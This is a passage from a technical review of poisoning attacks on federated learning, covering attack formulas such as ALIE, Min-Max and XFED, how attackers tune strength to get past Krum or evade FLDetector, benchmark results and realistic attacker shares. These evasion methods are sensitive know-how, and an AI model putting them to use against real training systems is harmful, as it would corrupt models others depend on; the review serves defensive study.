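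*PoisonedFL* also criticizes earlier attacks, including MPAF, ALIE and Min-Max, for coordinating the attackers within a round but not between rounds. An attack that always opposes the current gradient changes direction whenever the gradient does, so its effects in different rounds can partly cancel out. The PoisonedFL attack is designed to send vectors that stay consistent over many rounds.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* instead describes ALIE and IPM as "time-coupled" attacks, which add a small but consistent bias in every round. For ALIE, both descriptions are partly right. The attackers keep no record of earlier rounds, but because standard deviations are always positive, the formula moves every parameter in the same direction each time.

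In XFED, the attack by Mouri and colleagues whose attackers work in isolation, each attacker computes its own honest update $g$ and sends

$$u = g + \mu\,p,$$

where $p$ is the opposite of $g$, scaled to length 1, or the opposite of its signs, also scaled. The direction based on standard deviations is not available, because a single client cannot measure how much clients differ. To set $\mu$, the attacker records how much each parameter of the shared model changed in every past round. It takes the median of these changes and adds $\lambda$ times their median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$, and Mouri and colleagues use $\lambda = 4$.

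Suppose a model with one parameter has changed by 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.11 in the last five rounds. The median is 0.11 and the median absolute deviation is 0.01, so $\mu$ is 0.15. An attacker whose honest update is 0.10 sends 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. The unusual change of 0.30 hardly affects the estimate.

The table summarises the attacks. The vector $s$ contains the standard deviations of the honest values.

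| Attack | What each attacker sends | What it has to know | Assumption it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | random numbers, alone or added to $g$ | at most its own gradient | every client follows the protocol |
| Sign flipping, scaling | $-g$ or $-\lambda g$ | its own gradient | one client has limited influence on an average |
| Label flipping | gradient on false labels | its own data | labels are true |
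| A Little Is Enough | $\bar g + z s$ | gradients from the attackers' own devices | harm needs large changes |
| Min-Max, Min-Sum | $\bar g + \gamma p$, with $\gamma$ limited by honest distances | the same, or all honest gradients | vectors close to honest ones are harmless |
| Inner product manipulation | $-\epsilon\,\bar g$ | the honest mean | a small distance from the honest mean ensures progress |
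| Mimic | a copy of one honest vector | that vector | attackers look different from honest clients |
| Fang and colleagues, on Krum | $\bar g - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar g)$ | the rule and honest gradients | Krum's choice is close to the honest mean |
| MPAF | $\lambda(w' - w_t)$ | the shared model | attackers need real clients with data |
| XFED | $g + \mu p$ | its own update and past shared models | attackers have to communicate |

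### Tuning the strength

Under Krum, a stronger attack does more damage up to a limit, beyond which Krum picks an honest vector and the attack has no effect. A test at a single strength can therefore miss the harmful range. For example, if Krum were tested against IPM only with $\epsilon = 100$, training would proceed as if there were no attack.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr find the limit by trial and error. Their search needs only a yes-or-no test, such as whether Krum picks the attackers' vector or whether the vector satisfies the Min-Max condition. It works as follows:

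1. The attacker starts with a large $\gamma$ and runs the test on the honest gradients it knows.
2. If the answer is no, it lowers $\gamma$ by a step. If the answer is yes, it records $\gamma$ and raises it by a step.
3. It halves the step each time and stops when $\gamma$ hardly changes any more.

In the example with independent noise, 20 clients and 4 attackers, Krum picks the attackers' vector as long as it lies within about $1.27\,\sigma$ of the honest average. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's search, started at $2\,\sigma$, tries 1.5, 1.25 and 1.375 next and converges on 1.27. Fang and colleagues' halving goes from 2 to 1 and stops, about a fifth short of the possible deviation. On handwritten digits, with attackers who had full knowledge, Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum reduced accuracy by 20.5 percentage points, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's reduced it by 33.9. The difference is partly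 due to the second attack's better choice of direction.

The search can fail if it starts too far from a strength that works. In the published pseudocode, the steps add up to half the starting value, so a search that begins at $10\,\sigma$ never gets below $5\,\sigma$. In this example it would find no strength that works, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that Krum is immune.

Attackers also need to tune the direction. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack on Krum pushed opposite to the average gradient, it reduced a classifier of shopping data to random guessing but raised accuracy on handwritten digits. Accuracy probably rose because Krum normally returns a single noisy gradient, and the attackers had given it something close to the average of all the gradients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) describes attacks that also adapt the direction to the dataset and the current model,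 using gradient ascent on the loss.

*FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum were ineffective in realistic federated training even when the server had no defence. If the push is opposite to an average update of length $\ell$, the attackers send

$$-\left(\frac{\gamma}{\ell} - 1\right)$$

times that average, so Min-Max is a scaling attack with a variable factor. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, the factor must exceed 4 to reverse the plain average, which requires a $\gamma$ of more than $5\ell$. But Min-Max limits $\gamma$ to roughly the distance between honest updates. After many local steps, honest updates can be long compared with the differences between them, and then the factor is too small. Earlier tests had mostly used single gradients or a few local steps. The *FedReview* experiments therefore mainly use a scaling attack with a suitable fixed factor.

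### Why surviving the list is not a proof

Experiments cannot prove a guarantee such as $(f, \kappa)$-robustness, because it must hold for any vectors the attackers send and a test covers only the vectors someone has tried. They can refute a claim of robustness, for which one successful attack is enough.

In Mouri and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits with 20% attackers, MPAF and PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points under two published defences, FLAME and FreqFed. XFED lowered it by about 80 points under each defence, although its attackers knew less than those in most attacks on the list. With the sign-based direction, XFED lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, so a test using that version alone would have made both defences look safe. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces an attack called Trapsetter, which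 lowered accuracy by a further 8 to 10% compared with earlier attacks, and warns against regarding existing defences as secure.

The most informative test is usually an attack designed against the defence itself. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested their own rule this way. The rule discards the vectors that lie furthest along the direction in which the vectors vary most. On three datasets where every client had similar data, the tailored attack did more damage than any other they tried. But the designers of a defence have little incentive to find the attack that breaks it, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

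Attacks can also be useful where a theorem already exists. The attack by Xie and colleagues showed that training can be left unprotected even when a proven bound on the distance holds. An attack can also raise the known lower limit on a rule's robustness coefficient $\kappa$. The tuned attack on Krum produces a squared error of about 1.7 times the honest spread, so Krum's $\kappa$ is at least about 1.7 for 4 attackers among 20 clients. The example with 9 ones and 11 zeros gave a lower limit of only 1.29.

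If all attackers push the trimmed mean in the same direction, enormous values are the worst they can send, because raising any client's value never lowers the result. With normally distributed noise, the squared error is then about 0.17 times the honest spread. The proven bound is 2.67, and even the best possible rule has a $\kappa$ of at least 0.33. Much of this gap arises because the definition of $\kappa$ also covers honest gradients far less regular than normal noise. An experiment that tries every attack on the list still uses the honest gradients of one dataset and one network, and the same rule can do much worse on others.

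## How do experiments vary the attacks and the share of attackers, and how realistic are they?

Most experiments simulate a few dozen to a few hundred clients, make 10% to 50% of them attackers and run a handful of published attacks. The results depend so much on the data, its split among clients and the tuning that few rankings of defences hold across tests. A 20% share of attackers is plausible in a federation of ten or twenty organisations, but among millions of phones an attacker would have to hijack or create hundreds of thousands of fake clients to reach it.

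### Choices behind a single accuracy figure

Experiments usually make 20% of clients attackers, a share that Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) call a common benchmark in *Decoding FL Defenses*. Experiments can vary the share by adding attackers to a fixed honest group or by turning honest clients into attackers. Allouah and colleagues added one to nine attackers to ten honest clients who held one digit each, so the honest data stayed the same. The benchmark in *SoK* keeps 50 clients and makes 5, 10 or 24 of them attackers. With 24 attackers, the model also loses nearly half of its honest training data. If Allouah and colleagues had converted four of their ten clients, the model could not have learned those four digits under any aggregation rule, and its low accuracy on a test of all ten would have looked like the rule's failure. When attackers replace honest clients, the right baseline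 is a run in which the remaining honest clients train alone.

How experimenters divide the data also affects the result. They usually start from a dataset with equally many images per class and divide it unevenly among clients. In the grouped split that Fang and colleagues used, clients form as many groups as there are classes, and each group gets an outsized share of one class, so clients within a group hold similar data. The alternative is to draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. A smaller Dirichlet parameter makes the mixes more uneven. Khan and colleagues found that Dirichlet splits look more like natural data, such as handwriting sorted by writer. They trained a clothing-image classifier with the trimmed mean, 100 clients and 20 attackers, who used the attack by Fang and colleagues. The table gives the accuracies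 in per cent.

| Split | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped, mildly uneven | 89 | 84 |
| Grouped, very uneven | 84 | 75 |
| Dirichlet, mildly uneven (0.5) | 88 | 80 |
| Dirichlet, very uneven (0.1) | 86 | 59 |

The attack does much more damage under the Dirichlet split than under the very uneven grouped split, even though the grouped split lowers accuracy more when nobody attacks. Honest updates lie further apart under the Dirichlet split, so malicious updates are harder to tell apart from them.

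Defences have settings too, such as a clipping radius. If experimenters tune them on the same attacks they later report, the score only measures how well the defence handles attacks its designers already knew. FedGuard is an extreme case, because its designers trained its classifier on imitations of known attacks and then tested it on known types. A sounder procedure is to fix every setting using some attacks, then test the defence on held-out attacks of a different kind. Min-Max and Min-Sum, for example, rest on almost the same idea, so tuning on one and testing on the other shows little about how the defence handles unfamiliar attacks.

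Finally, experimenters have to condense many runs into one figure. Suppose a rule keeps 90% accuracy under seven attacks and falls to 10% under an eighth, while another rule keeps 78% under all eight. The first rule has the better average, 80%, but an attacker who can try all eight will choose the one that cuts accuracy to 10%. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object to reporting only the last round, because accuracy under attack can swing widely from round to round. They average over the last 10% of rounds and also report the standard deviation. Allouah and colleagues recorded the best accuracy during training, but a server without clean test data cannot tell which round was the best.

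### A benchmark with 2,040 settings

*SoK* combines 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, which makes 2,040 settings. Eight of the attacks are untargeted, and the others flip labels or plant backdoors. The datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Every client takes part in every round. One training algorithm amounts to FedAvg with equal weights, and its runs have 4 attackers among 20 clients, as in the running example. The table gives the accuracy in per cent under each untargeted attack in these runs, averaged over the defences.

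| Attack | Digits, even data | Digits, uneven data | Photographs, even data | Photographs, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 65.0 | 76.9 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Sign flipping | 81.4 | 56.6 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| A Little Is Enough | 53.1 | 56.8 | 74.9 | 73.3 |
| Inner product manipulation | 71.2 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 65.9 |
| Fang and colleagues, on Krum | 76.0 | 54.3 | 64.9 | 54.8 |
| Min-Max | 91.4 | 35.2 | 73.9 | 71.7 |
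| Min-Sum | 91.0 | 24.5 | 73.9 | 71.3 |
| Mimic | 96.9 | 90.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Without an attack, the defences averaged 98.5% on evenly spread digits, 91.4% on uneven digits and about 73.5% on the photographs.

No attack does the most damage in every setting. Min-Sum did more damage than any other attack when the digits were spread unevenly across clients, but little when they were spread evenly. This fits its design, since its vectors may be only as far from the honest ones as the honest ones are from one another. A Little Is Enough was the most damaging attack on evenly spread digits and had no visible effect on the photographs. Its strength formula depends only on the numbers of clients and attackers, so with 4 attackers among 20 clients it gives a push of 0.16 standard deviations on both datasets. *SoK* concludes that attackers have to tune the strength by hand.

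Across all its runs, *SoK* ranks random noise, sign flipping and the attack by Fang and colleagues as the most effective untargeted attacks. Khan and colleagues class noise and sign flipping as naive attacks that make a defence look better than it is. Both assessments can be right, because *SoK* averages over 17 defences, and several of them, including some designed against backdoors, let large random vectors through. Noise and sign flipping rank high largely because of those defences. A designer learns little from testing these two attacks on a rule such as Krum, which discards distant vectors.

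The next table shows the accuracy of selected defences in the same runs, averaged over the untargeted attacks. DnC is Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own rule.

| Defence | Digits, even data | Digits, uneven data | Photographs, even data | Photographs, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Krum | 72.0 | 45.8 | 73.7 | 57.5 |
| MultiKrum | 65.5 | 47.0 | 73.6 | 71.5 |
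| Trimmed mean | 75.1 | 48.8 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 85.9 | 59.7 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Geometric median | 81.8 | 44.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Bulyan | 65.3 | 45.9 | 72.7 | 71.4 |
| Centred clipping | 84.7 | 62.4 | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| Bucketing with Krum | 45.9 | 29.5 | 54.3 | 44.7 |
| FLAME | 85.9 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 68.0 |
| DnC | 97.6 | 74.5 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| FLTrust | 93.3 | 90.8 | 72.7 | 70.8 |

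DnC ranks first in three columns and second to FLTrust on the unevenly split digits, but FLTrust's server has a small clean dataset from the same distribution as the clients' data. The other methods' rankings vary more between columns. On the unevenly split digits, the plain average beats Krum, MultiKrum, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Bulyan. On the unevenly split photographs, it beats only bucketing.

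Two features of the benchmark's design favour some defences over others. The benchmark includes the version of Fang and colleagues' attack that was built against Krum, but omits the attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tailored to DnC. The numbers of clients and attackers also put bucketing at a disadvantage. *SoK* lists the condition that $2f+2$ must be smaller than the number of buckets. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, even buckets of two fail this condition, because $2f+2$ and the number of buckets are both 10.

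In a separate test on digits with 50 clients, *SoK* raised the attacker share from 10% to 48%. Krum's average accuracy fell by about 35% and FLAME's by about 20%, while DnC and FLTrust lost about 1%. Krum's original guarantee covers at most 23 attackers among 50 clients, one fewer than the 24 at the 48% share. DnC's small loss is harder to reconcile with theory, because the lowest robustness coefficient any rule can achieve, $f/(n-2f)$, rises from 0.125 to 12 between these two shares. The three untargeted attacks in the test must therefore have been far from the worst case, at least on a dataset as easy as this one.

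FLAME, which groups updates by direction, shortens the long ones and adds noise, ranked well against older attacks. But the newer XFED attack lowered its accuracy on digits by about 80 percentage points, while a defence with trusted data again did much better. The advantage of trusted data therefore persists across these changes of attack and share of attackers, while the ranking of the other rules depends on which attacks the experimenters include.

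In the benchmark, untargeted attacks also did more harm when clients sent a single gradient per round (FedSGD) than with FedAvg. But the number of clients and the share of attackers differed too, so the training algorithm is not the only possible cause.

### How fifty papers tested their defences

Khan and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defences and identified six choices that can make a defence look stronger than it is. They then retested three defences with other choices. The table lists how common each choice is and one result from the retests.

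| Choice | Papers | Result of varying it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only on handwritten digits | about 30% | With FedAvg, the trimmed mean lost at most 2 percentage points on digits and up to 50 on colour photographs |
| Spreading data evenly | about 50% | Accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as data became more uneven |
| Sending one gradient per round | about 40% | An attack on digits cut accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds, but only from 98% to 96% with FedAvg, which needed 50 rounds |
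| Leaving out large systems that sample clients | 76% | An attack that worked with 20% attackers failed with fewer than 5% |
| Using only simple attacks | about 40% | Accuracy was 59% under a strong attack and 51% under a stronger one |
| Reporting only the shared model's accuracy | 96% | The shared model had 66% under attack, and most clients had less |

Overall accuracy can mislead even without differences between clients. Khan and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the photographs in every class but one. An attack then reduced overall accuracy to 48%, compared with 43% on the balanced dataset, so the model trained on less data seemed more robust. But its accuracy averaged over the ten classes was only 27%, because the common class had raised the overall figure.

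In tests of a defence called FLDetector, the results depended heavily on whether the attack targeted the defence itself. FLDetector's server predicts each client's next update from the client's last update and how much the model has changed since, then removes clients whose updates keep deviating from the prediction. When attackers slightly altered images or labels, it found every attacker on two simple datasets and none on a collection of handwritten characters from many writers.

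Khan and colleagues then designed an attack for FLDetector. The attackers compute the same prediction as the server and add a harmful vector about as long as an ordinary prediction error. The experiments covered four datasets, two training algorithms and attacker shares of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Some attackers escaped detection in 30 of the 32 combinations, and all of them did in 20. A share of 5% was enough, so a test of FLDetector that only raised the share would have missed the weakness. The server also removed honest clients, wrongly flagging 39% to 48% of them on the digits dataset with one gradient per round.

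A defence should also beat a simple alternative. FedRecover tries to repair a model after an attack by estimating honest clients' updates, so that it needs to contact them in only some rounds. In one test, it reached about 76% accuracy with exact updates in a fifth of the rounds, while retraining from scratch with the honest clients reached about 80% with the same amount of communication. On a digit-recognition task, saving every client's updates in every round took about 200 GB.

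### What share could an attacker reach among phones?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), which had two Google researchers among its four authors, was the first paper to argue in full that production systems face only tiny shares of attackers. Attack papers at the time assumed shares of up to 25%, and defence papers up to 50%. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million hijacked phones. The paper therefore tested shares of 1% and less. The table gives accuracy in per cent with plain averaging.

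| Data | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% of clients send harmful vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Colour photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

*Back to the Drawing Board* overstates this evidence when it calls plain averaging "highly robust" and presents the result as a contradiction of earlier claims that one attacker can keep it from converging. Blanchard and colleagues proved that an attacker who takes part in a round can set that round's average to any vector, and an experiment with particular attacks cannot refute that lemma. A tiny share of attackers makes this happen less often. If the server draws 50 clients per round and 0.01% of the population are attackers, an attacker is drawn about once in 200 rounds, and the honest rounds in between can repair some of the damage. The loss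 of 9 or 10 percentage points to one client in 10,000, as on the characters and the shopping records, is also substantial.

The case for simple defences is stronger. With 1% attackers, models trained with the paper's robust rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings. Shortening every update above a fixed length protected the model as well as the more sophisticated rules did. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was enough to defend against data poisoning, because more false data produce longer and more harmful updates.

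Some defences reduce accuracy more than the attacks they prevent. With 1,000 clients, photographs distributed unevenly among them and no attack, the plain average, the trimmed mean and the length limit all reached 86.6% accuracy. MultiKrum reached 86.2%, DnC 86.1%, the coordinate-wise median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. On this dataset, switching from the plain average to Krum would lower accuracy by about 40 points to avoid a loss of 4 points from an attack.

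Khan and colleagues repeated the argument at a larger scale in 2025. They trained a small language model on data from 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, with the server drawing 50 of these clients in each of 1,500 rounds. When 20% of clients were attackers, more than 60,000 accounts, the attack by Fang and colleagues clearly harmed a model trained with the plain average. Below 5%, it had no noticeable effect. But Fang and colleagues designed their attack to get past robust rules, and a plain average has no filter. An attacker who knew the server used one could send much larger vectors, so this result is weak evidence of the worst that 5% could do.

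Chen and colleagues consider a 1% to 10% share of attackers realistic. They criticise experiments in which a fixed number of attackers takes part in every round. They calculate that if the server draws 10 of 100 clients at random, 71 of the 100 must be attackers for a round to contain at least four attackers with 99% probability. (Their figure treats the ten draws as independent. If the server draws ten different clients, 69 are enough.) Fixed participation is therefore a strong assumption, but smaller groups may still be harmful because attackers can wait for favourable rounds. With 20 attackers among the 100 clients, about 11% of rounds include four or more.

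They also put the chance of an attack that lasts five rounds at 0.001%, which is the probability that the server draws one particular client five times in a row ($0.1^5$). Attackers who cooperate need the server to draw only one of them in each round. If 10 of the 100 clients are attackers, the probability that it draws at least one of them in each of five given rounds is about 13%.

Two more of their restrictions concern what attackers can do. Attackers should not be able to see honest updates before choosing their own, because waiting for the slowest honest client could make them miss the deadline. They should also not magnify their updates, because that visibly lowers the model's accuracy. The second restriction suits backdoor attackers, who want to go unnoticed. An attacker who wants to ruin the model has less reason to avoid visible damage, although an operator who notices it can return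 to an earlier model.

### What the platforms implement

Chen and colleagues also list 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from companies and five from universities. All of them support FedAvg, but only three offer robust aggregation rules. IBM's platform has Krum, Alibaba's has Krum and Bulyan among others, and Flower, a widely used open-source framework which they count as academic, has Krum and Bulyan. For the other 11, they list no protection against poisoning. Four of the nine company platforms support secure aggregation. IBM's has both secure aggregation and Krum, though a server cannot simply use the two together.

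The platforms probably lack robust rules partly because these rules take more computing time and may lower accuracy. In a timing test by *SoK* with a small network, most rules based on robust statistics took 15 to 53 times as long as the plain average. That slowdown may not matter because the average is so quick to compute, but the slowest defence took about 1.7 million times as long. *Back to the Drawing Board* reported in 2022 that plain averaging was the only rule used in actual applications.

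In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues simulated 100 clients, drew ten per round and used FedAvg without any defence. They trained models on images, text, hospital records and shopping records, with 1% to 10% attackers. In the "ideal" setting, all clients had similar data and equally good devices and connections, except that the handwriting dataset kept its natural split. In the "practical" setting, clients differed in their data, devices and connections.

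Backdoor attacks that succeeded almost everywhere in the ideal setting gave inconsistent results in the practical one. On the hospital records, one attack stayed effective at every share of attackers, while three others did not. On the shopping records, one attack succeeded at a particular share, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed. Adding attackers did not always make an attack more successful. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text.

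These results bear only indirectly on Byzantine clients. Chen and colleagues also implemented untargeted attacks but left out the results because they were incomplete. The two settings, as they define them, differ in the clients' data, devices and connections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a smaller attacker share or of random sampling. With 100 clients, 1% is a single attacker, whom the server draws about once in ten rounds and who then has roughly a tenth of the weight. In a system that draws 1,000 phones per round, 1% means about ten attackers in every round, each with a thousandth of the weight.

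### Small federations, fake clients and the worst case

The argument from cost assumes a large population. In a federation of ten hospitals, a single attacker is already 10% of the clients, so 4 attackers among 20 clients is a reasonable running example. Khan and colleagues themselves point out that small federations are widely used and that tests on them remain significant. *Back to the Drawing Board* argues that attacks on such federations are unlikely to be a major risk, because organisations sign contracts and have professionals maintain their software. In its experiments, data poisoning had no effect on small federations, even with plain averaging.

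The Byzantine model covers mistakes as well as malice, and contracts deter malice better than they prevent mistakes. If 4 of 20 hospitals install the same faulty update to the software that prepares their images, 20% of the clients send wrong vectors without any break-in. None of these benchmarks measures how common such faults are.

For phones, the argument counts the cost of hijacking other people's devices, but an attacker may be able to register fake clients instead, as MPAF assumes. In a system with a million honest phones, 250,000 fake clients would make up 20% of all clients. The cost of registering them depends on how carefully the operator checks new registrations, which a benchmark cannot measure. If the checks work, the tiny shares in *Back to the Drawing Board* are a reasonable estimate. Otherwise, the share of attackers can reach one half, at which point robust aggregation rules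 cannot guarantee anything.

Attackers can also take part more often than honest phones. If they take part ten times as often, attackers who make up 1% of the population supply about 9% of the updates.

Planning for the worst case also protects against attacks that no benchmark includes yet, but it can reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. In the 2022 comparison with 1,000 clients, the trimmed mean and the length limit caused no such loss. In the earlier test with 16 clients and very uneven data, preparing the trimmed mean for 4 attackers lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. Preparing for a high share of attackers can therefore reduce accuracy most in small federations with very different members, which is also where such a share is most plausible.
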